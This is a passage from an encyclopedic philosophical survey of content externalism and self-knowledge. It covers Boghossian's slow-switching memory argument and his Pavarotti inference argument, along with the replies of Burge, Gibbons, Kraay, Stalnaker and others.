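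Brueckner and Burge pointed to another way of losing knowledge. Suppose that Henry, driving through ordinary countryside, knows that there is a barn nearby. He then crosses into the district full of façades. There is still a real barn nearby, and he still believes that there is and has forgotten nothing, but he may no longer know it. The switch to Twin Earth could also make Oscar lose his knowledge of his past thoughts. A defender of Boghossian might stipulate that Oscar meets every condition for knowing by memory what he was thinking. Brueckner answers that this contradicts the story, since the switch is the kind of event that stops Oscar from meeting them.

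Burge's account explains how a switch could destroy Oscar's knowledge of a past thought even though the mere threat of one did not destroy his knowledge on the pier. On the pier, Oscar's judgment contained the thought it was about, so if he had been thinking about twin water, he would have judged that he was. His report ten years later does not contain the original thought, so it may ascribe a thought about one liquid when the original was about the other. A compatibilist should therefore expect Oscar to be able to know a thought while he has it and fail to know it later, which the first premise denies.

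Brueckner also considered what happens if Oscar returns to Earth and stays long enough to recover the concept of water. Oscar again says, "On the pier I was thinking that the water was cold," and the sentence is now true. Brueckner was prepared to call this a memory but not knowledge. If Oscar does not know he was ever moved, he cannot rule out the relevant alternative that he is thinking with the wrong concept. If he has heard about the moves but does not know which planet he is on, his belief is not even justified.

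Kraay doubts that this is memory, because Oscar is right only by happening to be on the planet where he can have the right concept. If his captors had left him on Twin Earth, he would have been wrong. Brueckner admits that the causal link between the old thought and the new report is "unusual", because one of the concepts has come and gone in between. Kraay thinks memories are caused differently from lucky true statements about the past, and that Brueckner's account cannot capture this difference.

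A person may be able to remember something without knowing it. Bernecker (2010) argues in *Précis of memory* that memory is logically independent of knowledge. If he is right, a perfect memory would not guarantee that Oscar keeps his knowledge, and the first premise is not the truism it seemed to be.

### Whether losing a concept is a way of forgetting

In the same 1997 paper, Brueckner attacked the second premise. On the replacement view, Oscar no longer has the right concept, so he uses the concept of twin water when he tries to recall his old thought, and he gets the thought wrong. Brueckner says that this is forgetting, so Boghossian was not entitled to stipulate that Oscar has forgotten nothing.

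Kraay replies that some failures of memory are not forgetting. If a botched lobotomy destroys much of what a patient knew, we would not say that she has merely forgotten it. People also tend to blame one another for forgetting things, and are more forgiving when someone's memory fails for reasons beyond her control. Kraay thinks that Oscar's loss, like the patient's, is a failure of memory but not a case of forgetting.

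Brueckner had seen that a person might fail to remember something without having forgotten it. In a note he suggested that someone who has forgotten a thing cannot answer questions about it confidently and correctly. A woman with no memory of a party might be able to answer such questions because a friend has just told her what happened. She would then not count as having forgotten the party, though she still would not remember it. Kraay finds this implausible because, unless the friend's story brings her memory back, she has still forgotten the party.

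Kraay is probably right about how people use "forget", but the argument does not depend on that. If forgetting includes every way of losing access to what one knew, then on the replacement view Oscar has forgotten something, and the second premise is false. If it includes only ordinary lapses, then Oscar has lost knowledge without forgetting, and the first premise is false. Boghossian needs a single meaning of "forget" that makes both premises true, and one is hard to find if Oscar's concepts have changed. Kraay allows that Brueckner's point could become an objection to the first premise.

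### Memories that keep their content

In a 1998 paper, Burge rejected the assumption made in the replies so far, that Oscar does not know what he was thinking on the pier. He holds that people have preservative memory, which keeps the content of an earlier thought through causal connections to it, whatever the surroundings at the time of recall. As Kraay quotes him, "the memory content is fixed by the content of the thinking that it recalls". On this view, Oscar's sentence about the pier is about H2O, as the original thought was, and it is true. If his memory is working properly, he also knows it.

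This reply requires the addition view, since Oscar must still have the concept of water. Burge argues that concepts are abilities, and that people do not generally lose old concepts when they move around and acquire new ones, especially if they have a good memory and still have uses for the old ones. Oscar uses his old concept of water whenever he thinks about water in his life before the move.

Ludlow objected that preservative memory does not fit with externalism. He said that even if some mechanism could freeze a content and store it indefinitely, it would preserve "the content of a thought which we could no longer have". Kraay answers that this begs the question. The old content is unavailable only if present surroundings determine the content of every present thought, and Burge and Gibbons deny that. They are still externalists, because on their view the content of Oscar's memory depends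 on a liquid outside him, even though it is on another planet and he last touched it ten years ago.

Gibbons explains in more detail how an old content could survive. In his story of the two cousins called Vinnie, whom you have never told apart, you ask one of them the time while the other is nowhere near. Five minutes later someone else asks you, and you answer, "Vinnie just said it was around ten." You are clearly talking about the cousin who answered you, although nothing in your mind distinguishes him from the other. Gibbons concludes that memory preserves reference, and he sees no reason why ten years should differ in principle from five minutes.

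He then separates what people store in memory from what they infer from it. You may have stored your date of birth but not the season you were born in. If someone asks about the season, you infer it so quickly that you seem to remember it. A stored belief gets its content from its own causal history, while an inferred belief gets its content from whatever went into the inference.

Oscar's sentence about the pier could come about in either way. His thought on the pier caused him to believe that he was having it, and that belief took its concept of water from the thought. If he still has the belief and is now expressing it, he is talking about H2O, and he knows what he was thinking. But suppose he has lost the belief and infers what he thought. He believes that he always notices when twin water is cold, and concludes that he must have noticed it on the pier. That conclusion is about twin water,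 and it is false. People are often unaware of making such inferences, so Oscar may be unable to tell by reflection whether he is expressing the old belief or inferring a new one.

Gibbons does not consider this a serious loss. He wants to save only direct knowledge of one's past thoughts, and knowledge by inference is only as good as its evidence. He adds that confusing the two liquids does not by itself make Oscar wrong about his thoughts. Suppose Oscar, who was still on Earth last year, sees XYZ with a purplish glint and says, "I was wrong last year to think that water never has a purplish glint." He is mistaken to count the XYZ as evidence against his old belief, but he may be right about what he used to believe.

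The table lists what each of these accounts implies about the sentence "On the pier I was thinking that the water was cold", spoken ten years after the move unless otherwise noted.

| Account | Liquid in the thought he ascribes to himself | Is the sentence true? | Does he know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludlow in 1995, Bernecker in 1998 | Twin water | No, according to Hofmann and Kraay | They say memory is still a source of knowledge |
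| Ludlow in 1999 | Twin water | No | No, though such beliefs can be useful |
| Brueckner, after one switch | Twin water | No | No, he has forgotten |
| Brueckner, after a return to Earth | Water | Yes | No |
| Bernecker since 2004 | Water | Yes | Not guaranteed, since memory need not be knowledge |
| Burge | Water | Yes | Yes |
| Gibbons, if he stored the belief | Water | Yes | Yes |
| Gibbons, if he inferred it from thoughts about twin water | Twin water | No | No |

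The memory argument fails on both views of the switch. If Oscar has lost the old concept, he has also lost knowledge he once had. If he still has the concept, he may not have lost the knowledge. Kraay prefers the second view because it lets Oscar keep his memories, which seems a good reason. A theory needs more support than Ludlow gave it if it implies that spending ten years abroad makes a man's memories of his thoughts false, even though he has forgotten nothing in the ordinary sense.

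### Telling the traveler and asking him

The third premise is appealing partly because of an imagined case. Someone tells Oscar about the switch, but not when it happened, and then asks, "On the pier, were you thinking about water or twin water?" Oscar cannot say. A compatibilist can reply, following Falvey and Owens, that answering the question requires comparative knowledge. Oscar may remember what he was thinking on the pier without knowing whether it is the same as what he thinks now when he looks at the sea.

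Gibbons thinks that on the pier Oscar had neither of the two concepts he now has of the liquids. Before Oscar heard about the switch, he treated anything he learned about either liquid as evidence about a single substance. Now that he knows there are two, he keeps his beliefs about them apart, and in Gibbons's view this gives him two new concepts. "Neither" is the right answer to a question about how Oscar conceived of the substance. To learn which liquid his thought referred to, he needs to find out where he was at the time, and nobody expects him to know that by reflection.

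Gibbons accepts that, on this answer, Oscar no longer has the concept he used on the pier and so can no longer think the thought he had there. He therefore no longer knows what that thought was. He would have kept this knowledge through the switch and lost it when someone told him the truth. That seems too strong. A jeweler who learns that "jade" covers two minerals can surely still remember thinking, years before, that jade was pretty. Gibbons could say that she remembers this using a later concept that covers both minerals, but then her memory would not preserve her old thought exactly. It seems better to say that Oscar keeps his old concept alongside the new ones and is unsure how they are related.

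Sanford Goldberg argued in the late 1990s that Boghossian's worry does not depend on the story about memory. Once Oscar takes the switches seriously, he sees that his words "I am thinking that water is wet" have two possible interpretations, and he cannot decide between them by reflection. Goldberg proposed that someone in this position does not know the content of his own thought, even while he is having it. Brueckner replied that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge. Goldberg's argument covers only people who recognize that a switch is a live possibility for them, so it does not show that externalism conflicts with self-knowledge in general. In *The Dialectical Context of Boghossian's Memory Argument* (2005), Goldberg replied to the original version on behalf of compatibilists.

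### Whether recall preserves anything

Burge's account may seem to require that memory work like a storeroom, which psychologists have long denied. According to the Stanford entry on memory, people who have seen part of a scene often remember portions that lay outside their view. More generally, they build recollections from pieces of different experiences, often adding things that were not in the original. David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith argued against Burge that if memory reconstructs the past in this way, every inference that relies on memory depends partly on empirical justification.

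In reply, Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, defends the claim that memory preserves content but says that its defenders have to specify a mechanism. She proposes "anaphoric thinking". In the sentence "Oscar bought a boat, and it leaked", the word "it" refers to the boat because of the earlier words, and the speaker does not have to identify the boat again. Lawlor thinks that a later thought can depend on an earlier one in a similar way. She treats this dependence as a basic feature of thinking and does not suppose that the mind contains anything like pronouns. If Oscar recalls the pier in this way, his word "water" refers to whatever his original thought was about, and he would not need a sample of H2O on Twin Earth. This would answer Ludlow's complaint that the old content is no longer available.

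Matthen argues in *Is Memory Preservation?* that memory preserves a trace rather than beliefs or images. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef of Lumière, a restaurant in Vancouver. When a friend told him that the restaurant now listed someone else, he came to believe that Feenie used to be the chef. His belief had changed, though he had forgotten nothing. Matthen concludes that the mind can build either belief from the stored trace, depending on what else the person knows.

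Matthen makes a similar case about images. People can often remember a scene as an onlooker would have seen it. Freud described a memory of himself and two other children playing in a sloping meadow. He cannot have stored that image from experience, since he never saw himself from across the meadow. A person who hears a tune can usually tell where it is coming from, but when she remembers it later, it seldom seems to come from anywhere. Matthen allows that all this may be only a small correction to Burge.

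For Oscar, the size of the correction depends on where his concept of water comes from when he rebuilds the memory. If it is part of the trace, he will recall a thought about H2O. If he supplies it at the time of recall, he may use the concept he has for the liquid in his taps, and Ludlow's early view would be right after all. Matthen's examples fit the first possibility better, because they show that reconstruction can change much of what people remember about a thing without changing which thing they remember. He changed the tense of his belief about the chef, but he was still thinking about the same man, and presumably would have been even if he had since met another Feenie. Freud never saw the meadow as he pictured it, but his picture was still of that meadow.

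Some theories of memory are harder to combine with Gibbons's appeal to causal history. He assumes that a stored belief has its own history, leading back to one liquid or the other. Many philosophers and psychologists now think that an experience slightly alters the connections in a network that also stores many other experiences, rather than leaving a separate trace. If so, ten years of swimming in XYZ have altered the same network that stores the morning on the pier, and the history of the stored state includes both liquids. A defender of Gibbons can reply that the network still produces a distinct representation of a single event when someone recalls it. But the defender would have to explain what ties that representation to the morning on the pier rather than to a similar morning on Twin Earth.

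According to the simulation theory, which Kourken Michaelian defends, remembering is a reliable way of imagining past events and requires no causal link to them. Many recollections do draw on traces of the events they represent, and Burge's account could still apply to those. But Oscar might picture the pier accurately using only pieces of later experiences on Twin Earth. Michaelian would count this as remembering, but it would preserve nothing from the original thought, so it is unclear which liquid the memory would be about.

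Richardson takes up the memory argument itself in an article for *Mind & Language*. The article offers elements of a theory of what episodic memories (memories of events in one's own life) represent, and uses memory science to defend externalism. In a talk on the same work, Richardson hoped that such an approach would replace treatments of slow switching that rely on reflection alone. But even if memory science showed that Oscar's recollection draws on a trace from the pier, we would still need the premise that a memory takes its content from its origin to conclude that the recollection is about H2O.

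Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, restates the view from his 2010 book that a memory needs the right kind of causal connection to the original thought, but its content need only be similar. He explains similarity in terms of entailment. If this means that what a person remembers must follow from what he originally thought, then Oscar may remember less than he thought on the pier, for example only that he was thinking that something was cold. He could not remember thinking that twin water was cold, because that does not follow from his having thought that water was cold.

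Bernecker also denies that memories have any mark that identifies them as memories. Something imagined can feel familiar, and a genuine memory can feel strange. Oscar therefore cannot tell by reflection whether his recollection of the pier has kept its old content, but even people who have never traveled cannot tell by reflection whether they are remembering a morning on a pier or imagining one.

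## Reasoning that changes subject without the reasoner noticing

If Oscar's memories of Earth are still about H2O, as Burge and Gibbons hold, he may draw a conclusion from one of them and a present belief about XYZ without noticing that the two are about different substances. Boghossian turned this possibility into another objection to externalism in the early 1990s. He argued that even if Oscar knows each thought as he has it, he may be unable to tell whether one of his thoughts supports another.

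### Two singers called Pavarotti

Boghossian's traveler is Peter, an opera lover who once saw the tenor Luciano Pavarotti swim in Lake Taupo in New Zealand. Someone moves Peter to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and he keeps up his interest in opera there. The albums he buys and the interviews he reads now come from another man, Twin Pavarotti, whom everyone around him calls "Pavarotti". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* sets out an argument in which Peter uses his memory of the lake:

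1. Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo.
2. The singer I heard last night is Pavarotti.
3. So the singer I heard last night once swam in Lake Taupo.

In the first line "Pavarotti" refers to the man on Earth, because Peter is expressing a memory of him. In the second it refers to Twin Pavarotti, because Peter's belief comes from hearing that man sing. Read this way, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. (Twin Pavarotti may have swum in a matching lake on Twin Earth, but Peter's memory is of the lake in New Zealand.)

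An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses but is valid only if the word keeps one sense throughout. A textbook example is "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark." Anyone who thinks about this for a moment will notice the two senses of "light", but Peter's argument will still look valid to him however long he thinks about it.

Burge's self-verifying judgments do not help Peter. He can truly judge "I am thinking that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo", and he can truly judge what he is thinking when he moves on to last night's singer. But to tell whether his argument is valid, he needs to know whether the name has the same content in both thoughts, and he cannot learn that from either judgment. Boghossian therefore called this sort of self-knowledge "hollow".

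The example requires the addition view, because Peter must have concepts of both singers. By 1994 Boghossian was arguing that externalists should accept this view.

Reasoning can change subject in this way without involving a proper name. In *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, Boghossian (2014) says he was always more interested in words like "water" than in names. A person may believe of an apple in front of him that it is wholesome, and also believe of the same apple that it is not, without being irrational, for example if he has failed to recognize it. Philosophers already leave such beliefs out when they assess how rational someone is, and an externalist could also leave out beliefs involving names. But leaving out beliefs about water and other kinds of thing would leave almost nothing to assess. The example in *The transparency of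 mental content revisited* (Boghossian 2010) is therefore about water. Peter remembers a lake on Earth, looks at a lake on Twin Earth and concludes that there is water in both.

People can reason like this without leaving Earth. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) describes Suzy, who grew up partly in Australia, at a time when "billion" there meant a million million, and partly in the United States, where it means a thousand million. She doesn't know exactly how much a billion is and defers to the experts in each country. In an Australian newspaper she reads that the American national debt is $13 billion. Back in the United States she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both reports are true, but she concludes that Gates could pay off the debt, which is about 245 times his fortune. If Australians had used the American scale, Suzy could have had the same experiences and drawn the same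 conclusion without equivocating, and her mistake would have been to believe a false newspaper report.

### Bad logic and bad luck

Peter would have avoided his mistake if his thoughts had satisfied the principle of transparency of content, which holds that a thinker whose introspection is working normally can tell by reflection alone whether two of their present thoughts have the same content. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian divides the principle into two independent claims. Transparency of sameness is the claim that if two thoughts involve the same concept, the thinker can know this by introspection, and transparency of difference is the corresponding claim for thoughts that involve different concepts.

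The principle amounts to the claim that people can tell by reflection alone whether two of their thoughts have the same content (armchair comparative knowledge). Falvey and Owens treated giving up this knowledge as a small loss, but Boghossian's argument makes the loss look larger, because people compare contents whenever they draw a conclusion from two premises.

He thinks that rationality needs transparency because people can fail in two ways, by lacking information or by mishandling the information they have. We criticize people for reasoning badly but not for being unlucky about the facts. Suppose that last night someone removed a woman's brain, put it in a vat and gave it ordinary experiences. This morning she believes that she is sitting at her desk. She is wrong about nearly everything around her, but she is not irrational. She would be irrational if she suddenly became convinced,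 for no reason, that she was a brain in a vat, even though she would then have more true beliefs.

A rational person can hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Someone who knows no chemistry might believe that water boils at 100 degrees and that H2O does not. But she should not believe both that water boils at 100 degrees and that water does not boil at 100 degrees. One of these thoughts denies the other, so she should be able to see the conflict without learning anything more about the world. She can see it only if she can tell that the thought she accepts is the same as the thought she denies. If she needed a laboratory to find that out, people could miss contradictions just because they lacked information, and we could no longer distinguish faulty reasoning from unlucky ignorance.

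The German logician Gottlob Frege protected this distinction by counting two thoughts as different if a rational person could accept one while rejecting the other. On this count, a rational person never both accepts and rejects the same thought. Externalists have no such guarantee, because they count thoughts partly by what is in the thinker's surroundings.

Boghossian states the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

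1. A rational person can avoid simple contradictions and simple fallacies by reflection alone.
2. Peter cannot avoid them by reflection alone.
3. Peter is fully rational.

Externalism seems to imply that Peter cannot avoid the fallacy, but the story gives no reason to doubt that he is rational. Boghossian wants to keep the claim that rational people can avoid such fallacies, so he takes the conflict to count against externalism.

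### Missing a sameness and missing a difference

Saul Kripke described a related mistake in 1979. Pierre speaks French and English and does not realize that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. He says in French that Londres is pretty and in English that London is not. Peter makes the reverse mistake when he treats two singers as one.

The two mistakes have opposite effects on reasoning. Pierre may contradict himself without noticing, and he will not draw some conclusions that follow from his beliefs. If he believes that Londres is pretty and that London has many buses, he will not conclude that some pretty city has many buses. Peter draws conclusions that do not follow and sees contradictions where there are none. If he remembered that Pavarotti could not swim and read on Twin Earth that "Pavarotti" swims every morning, he would think that either his memory or what he read must be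 wrong.

Pierre's case is less useful against externalism, because an externalist can say that he has two concepts of one city. Boghossian gives a version in which Burge's externalism seems to rule out this reply. Paul learns the word "chat" from his French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all *chats* have tails. Later he visits English cousins who own a Manx, a tailless breed, and comes to believe that not all cats have tails. He defers to French speakers about "chat" and to English speakers about "cat", and both groups use their word to express the concept of a cat. If deferring to each group gives him its concept, he has contradicted himself and cannot discover this by reflection.

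The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a scientist who reasonably rejects the new hypothesis that water is H2O. If the content of the word "water" were just the substance it refers to, the scientist would believe that water is not identical to itself, which would make an ignorant person look absurd. Most externalists can avoid this result by holding that "water" and "H2O" express different concepts of one substance. They cannot deal with Peter in the same way, because giving him two concepts caused the difficulty.

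### Thinking that water is wet at least twice

Ludlow used an inference of this kind in 1999 to attack Burge's idea of preservative memory. His traveler has just fallen into some XYZ. In Oscar's mouth the reasoning would be:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. Ten years ago I was thinking that water is wet.
3. So I have thought that water is wet at least twice.

If Oscar's memory has preserved its content, his present thought is about XYZ and the one he remembers is about H2O. The two premises then do not report two occurrences of one thought. Ludlow complained that preservative memory turns an argument that seems sound into one that is not. (A sound argument is valid and has true premises.)

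Kraay accepts this result and denies that it is embarrassing. He says the argument is unsound, but no stranger than the reasoning of someone who sees Venus in the morning and calls it Phosphorus, sees it in the evening and calls it Hesperus, and concludes that she has seen two stars.

The comparison with Oscar doesn't quite fit. Like Pierre, the stargazer fails to see that what she takes for two things is one, and she has an ordinary false belief that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. She could state this belief, and an astronomer could correct it. If she added it to her premises, her argument would be valid, so her only mistake is about astronomy. Oscar has no such belief to state, because he has one word and thinks there is one liquid. Kraay's example shows that arguments can be less sound than they seem, but Boghossian's worry was about *why* Oscar's argument fails.

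The argument is also unsound on Ludlow's own account. If Oscar's memory has shifted so that it is now about XYZ, the argument is valid, but its second premise is false because Oscar was not thinking about XYZ ten years ago. Several philosophers have tried to defend Peter in the same way, by treating his argument as valid but with a false premise, so that his mistake is about the facts and not in his logic.

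### Keeping to one singer

The exchange is easiest to follow if "Pavarotti" refers to the same man throughout Peter's argument. The table shows the possible readings. The conclusion does not contain the name and is false on every reading.

| "Pavarotti" in the memory of the lake | "Pavarotti" in the line about last night | Memory true? | Line about last night true? | Argument valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
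| Pavarotti | Twin Pavarotti | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pavarotti | Pavarotti | Yes | No | Yes |
| Twin Pavarotti | Twin Pavarotti | No | Yes | Yes |

Stephen Schiffer proposed in 1992, and Burge in 1998, that a later use of a word in a piece of reasoning takes its content from an earlier one, as a pronoun does. If Peter begins with his memory of the lake and then uses the name again, it refers to the man on Earth in both lines. He is then wrong about whom he heard last night, like someone who takes a stranger for a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Goldberg among those who hold that the name refers to one singer throughout, and suggests that it may be more natural to choose Twin Pavarotti for both lines. Tye reached that reading in 1998 from the replacement view. A problem with this reading is that it makes Peter's memory of the lake false, although he saw exactly what he seems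 to remember.

Boghossian rejects Burge's version because it makes the content of Peter's thoughts depend on their order, an objection he credits to Jessica Brown. The name refers to Pavarotti if Peter starts from the lake, but to Twin Pavarotti if he starts from last night's concert, in which case his memory of the lake is false. Swapping the first two premises of an argument should not change their content.

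Burge could reply that pronouns also depend on order, and that we don't consider this a problem. But the objection is stronger if we consider what Peter believed beforehand. At breakfast he thought "the singer I heard last night is Pavarotti", and his thought was true. At noon he recalls the lake, uses the same words as his next premise, and thinks something false. It is hard to believe that remembering the lake changed his mind about the concert. If it didn't, the premise in his argument is not the belief he meant to reason from.

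de Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, makes a related criticism. Even if Burge succeeds in making every such argument valid, Peter still doesn't know which argument he has given. He cannot tell whether he has reasoned from a true memory to a mistake about last night or from a false memory and a true belief about last night. That seems right, and it matters if Peter later learns that his conclusion is false and wants to know which premise to give up.

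### A premise the traveler never states

In T. Parent's 2017 solution, the name refers to different men, and Peter tacitly assumes that the man he saw in the lake is the man he hears on Twin Earth. Adding this assumption as a premise makes his argument valid, but the assumption is false. Rational people often reason from false assumptions, and Peter has had no reason to suspect this one.

Brown had already raised a difficulty for solutions of this kind. The added premise must contain a concept of each singer, and it helps only if Peter takes those concepts to match the ones in his other premises. If that requires further tacit assumptions, those will contain concepts that must match too, and so on without end. Parent answers that the regress may be harmless, and may even describe Peter's mind correctly. This is plausible if tacit assumptions are only things Peter is disposed to take for granted.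 Most people are disposed to accept, without effort, that 5 is less than 6, that 6 is less than 7, and so on forever.

Boghossian objects, using the two liquids as his example, that Peter could not think the missing premise on purpose. Someone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask even a silly question like whether coriander is diamond. Peter supposedly has concepts of both water and twin water, but he cannot set out to ask whether one is the other, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts. If he happened to think that twin water is water, he would believe he had thought that water is water. Boghossian wonders whether someone who cannot combine two concepts really has both of them. This could be a reason to doubt the addition view.

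He also quotes Laura Schroeter on a simpler inference. You think that Bush smirks and that Bush swaggers, and you conclude that someone both smirks and swaggers. It does not occur to you to ask whether this is one man or two, because your thoughts seem to be about the same person. Peter's thoughts about Pavarotti seem this way to him too, and he would find it absurd to add a premise to guard against a change of subject.

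Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye suggested in a 2012 book that the assumption could be about concepts rather than singers. They compare Peter to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs. The listener does not know that the speaker used "Rudolph" for a reindeer in the premise and for a human being in the conclusion. The listener is not at fault if he reasonably believed that the name had one meaning. Likewise, Peter is rational if he reasonably believes that he is using one concept throughout.

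Boghossian replies that few people have beliefs about their concepts, and many who lack them might still be in Peter's position. There is also a threat of regress, because Peter's belief about his concepts would have to come from good reasoning to count as rational. If good reasoning doesn't require avoiding simple fallacies, it would seem to require a further reasonable belief that there are no fallacies in *that* reasoning.

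### Treating two concepts as one

In a postscript to their book, Sainsbury and Tye gave up the appeal to beliefs. They said that Peter *treats* his two concepts as one, and that he can do this rationally without any belief about concepts. Mikkel Gerken had a similar idea in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerken holds that Peter has a false presupposition that consists in a cognitive competence. People have to keep track of what they are thinking about from one thought to the next, and most do it well. Peter seems rational because he uses this skill when he carries the name "Pavarotti" from one line to the next. This doesn't start a regress, because the skill is part of how he reasons and not another premise.

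On Gerken's account, Peter has some warrant for his false conclusion, not just an excuse, because the skill usually leads to the truth. He apparently has no warrant on Parent's account, because his conclusion depends on a false assumption.

Boghossian is sympathetic to the idea of treating concepts as the same, but he asks what distinguishes Peter from a careless reasoner. His example is a television pundit who boasted, "I used to be on welfare and food stamps and no one helped me." The pundit also reasons as if everything were in order, and may still feel that it is after lazy reflection. Boghossian argues that we can't distinguish the two by saying that the pundit's contradiction is obvious on reflection and Peter's equivocation is not, because this assumes what is in dispute, that two concepts can differ without reflection revealing the difference.

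Gerken can answer without using the tempting reply. The pundit failed to exercise a skill that he presumably had, while Peter exercised his properly in surroundings where it happened to fail. The drawback of this answer is that the value of the skill depends on the surroundings, as the value of Henry's eyesight did. If someone constantly moved Peter between the planets, his habit of carrying a name from one thought to the next would regularly lead him to false conclusions. It would then be less clear that his conclusions had any warrant, although he would be thinking just as carefully as before.

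### One file for two singers

François Recanati (2012) thinks a concept is like a file in which a person collects information about one thing. Peter has put everything he learned about both singers into one file. Recanati concludes that Peter's confusion leaves "Pavarotti" without a determinate referent in either line. Peter therefore does not equivocate, because he would have to refer to one man and then to the other, and he never definitely refers to either.

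Field's theory of partial reference shows how this could work. If the name refers to the man on Earth, Peter's premise about the lake is true and his premise about last night is false. If it refers to Twin Pavarotti, the reverse is true. Either way, the argument is valid but has a false premise. Since neither premise is true on both readings, neither is determinately true, not even the one that records Peter's accurate memory of what he saw at the lake.

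Parent objects that this changes the example. Boghossian stipulated that Peter had been through a slow switch, so by the time of the argument the name in the premise about last night definitely refers to Twin Pavarotti. But Boghossian may not be entitled to stipulate this. He can decide how long Peter has lived on Twin Earth and which records he owns, but what Peter's words then refer to depends on the correct theory of reference. An externalist who thinks that the old and new sources of Peter's information leave the reference unsettled can reject the stipulation. This defense doesn't work if the traveler's memory and present belief each have a single clear source, as Peter's do in Boghossian's version.

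### What the interpreter is trying to explain

Robert Stalnaker, in a 2008 book, agrees with Boghossian that a theory of content must keep errors of reasoning apart from errors of fact, but he thinks Boghossian is wrong to look inside Peter for the contents of his thoughts. On Stalnaker's view, we ascribe thoughts to people to explain what they do, and we describe the world as they take it to be. Which description is correct may depend on what we are trying to explain. Jackman defends a similar view. To explain why Peter greets Twin Pavarotti like an old acquaintance, we may say that he seems to remember Twin Pavarotti swimming in the lake, but to report what he saw years ago, we may say that he remembers Pavarotti. Both philosophers think there is no further fact about which man Peter is really thinking of.

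Stalnaker's own example is John, who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another and takes them for a single ship. John thinks "this ship is an aircraft carrier" while pointing at the bow and "this ship is British" while pointing at the stern, and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbor. Stalnaker would say that John falsely presupposes that the two are one ship. On this view, someone can presuppose something just by failing to recognize that it could be false, so John need not have considered the question or have an answer encoded in his brain. This avoids the objection that Peter could not think the missing premise, because he doesn't have to think it.

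Boghossian replies that there must be limits on ascribing presuppositions, or nobody would ever reason badly. Stalnaker seems to rely on John understanding at once if someone told him "this ship is a carrier and that one isn't." Peter has no second word for twin water, so he would hear "this stuff is water and not water" as a contradiction. He would need a lesson in chemistry and some philosophy to understand it. But a person does not presuppose everything that a long enough lesson would lead them to accept. Boghossian imagines giving an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without realizing that it depends on the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture. He would not have been presupposing a conjecture he had never heard of. If Peter has to accept the lesson *rationally*, Stalnaker needs an account of rationality to say what Peter presupposes, but the presupposition was meant to explain why Peter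 is rational.

Boghossian also replies that if the content of Peter's thoughts depends on an interpreter's purposes and beliefs, the content of those purposes and beliefs must either depend on another interpreter, and so on, or be settled without one. In the latter case, what some people are thinking does not depend on anyone's purposes, and it would be odd if Peter were an exception. An interpretivist might accept the chain of interpreters, but would then have to explain how anyone's thoughts come to have a definite content.

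### Reasoning without transparency

Other externalists accept that Peter equivocates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ruth Millikan, Timothy Williamson, Brown and Schroeter in connection with the view that transparency was an illusion inherited from Descartes. They argue that if contents depend on the outside world, nobody should have expected to compare them by looking inward. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria conclude that being rational, like being moral, can be partly a matter of luck. On this view Peter was unlucky, because a man who stayed on Earth could go through the same steps and reason validly.

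It seems harsh to call Peter irrational for a mistake that care could not have prevented. It is also unnecessary, since we can ask whether his argument is valid without asking whether he was careful. Boghossian denies that a careful reasoner can argue invalidly in cases this simple, but this already happens in conversation. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* gives the inference from "you said hello" and "you smiled" to "you said hello and smiled", which is valid only if "you" refers to the same person each time. Someone who mistakes identical twins for one person and makes this inference about them has equivocated, but he has not been illogical in any sense that deserves blame. This is so whether or not externalism is true of words like "water".

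Boghossian can answer that thoughts about "you" and "this", like the belief about the apple, are among those we leave out when we assess rationality. But we do assess such thoughts. A detective who reasons that *this* man had a key and *this* man had a motive is reasoning well or badly, and we would think less of her if she lost track of which suspect she meant. If we can excuse her when a suspect's twin has deceived her, we can excuse Peter too. This does not explain exactly what separates the excusable cases from the pundit's, but everyone has to explain that difference. Boghossian agrees that failures of transparency are a challenge for any theory of concepts.

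Even without transparency, a reasoner can check much of his reasoning by reflection alone. Peter can make sure that his argument has a valid form, that he has grounds for each premise and that he is not relying on a word he knows to be ambiguous. The pundit could have caught his mistake this way. Boghossian points out that Peter's inferences are valid in a narrow sense, which concerns only the pattern of the reasoning. He offers this notion of validity to opponents of externalism, but externalists can use it too. de Sá Pereira, who accepts that Peter equivocates, likewise holds that only logical and formal abilities are "in the head".

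Peter cannot tell by reflection alone whether his repeated term has the same content throughout the argument, and so whether his premises support his conclusion. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, argues that this is a particular problem for Burge, who takes a person's reasons to be rational relations between mental states. If a switch can stop Peter from knowing whether two of his thoughts are related in this way, it can stop him from knowing his reasons. Burge bases people's entitlement to self-knowledge on their ability to review those reasons, but Peter could review his argument as conscientiously as the juror reviewed her belief and still approve it.

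Burge has some room to answer, because he requires only that people's judgments about their reasons be *normally* correct, and a few undetected equivocations in a lifetime would not change that. Peter could then be as confident in his logic as a careful bookkeeper is in her sums. She can check every addition and still get the wrong total if someone has entered one of the figures in a different currency.

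## How a traveler could find out that a concept has shifted

Oscar does not suspect that his concept has shifted, and even if he did, he would still have to work out what to check. Burge (1988) describes a traveler who has more information. His captors have moved him between Earth and Twin Earth for decades, each time leaving him long enough to acquire the local concepts. Then someone tells him about the moves and asks him to pick out the periods he spent on Twin Earth. Burge thinks he cannot do this by comparing his thoughts from different times, because they felt the same on both planets.

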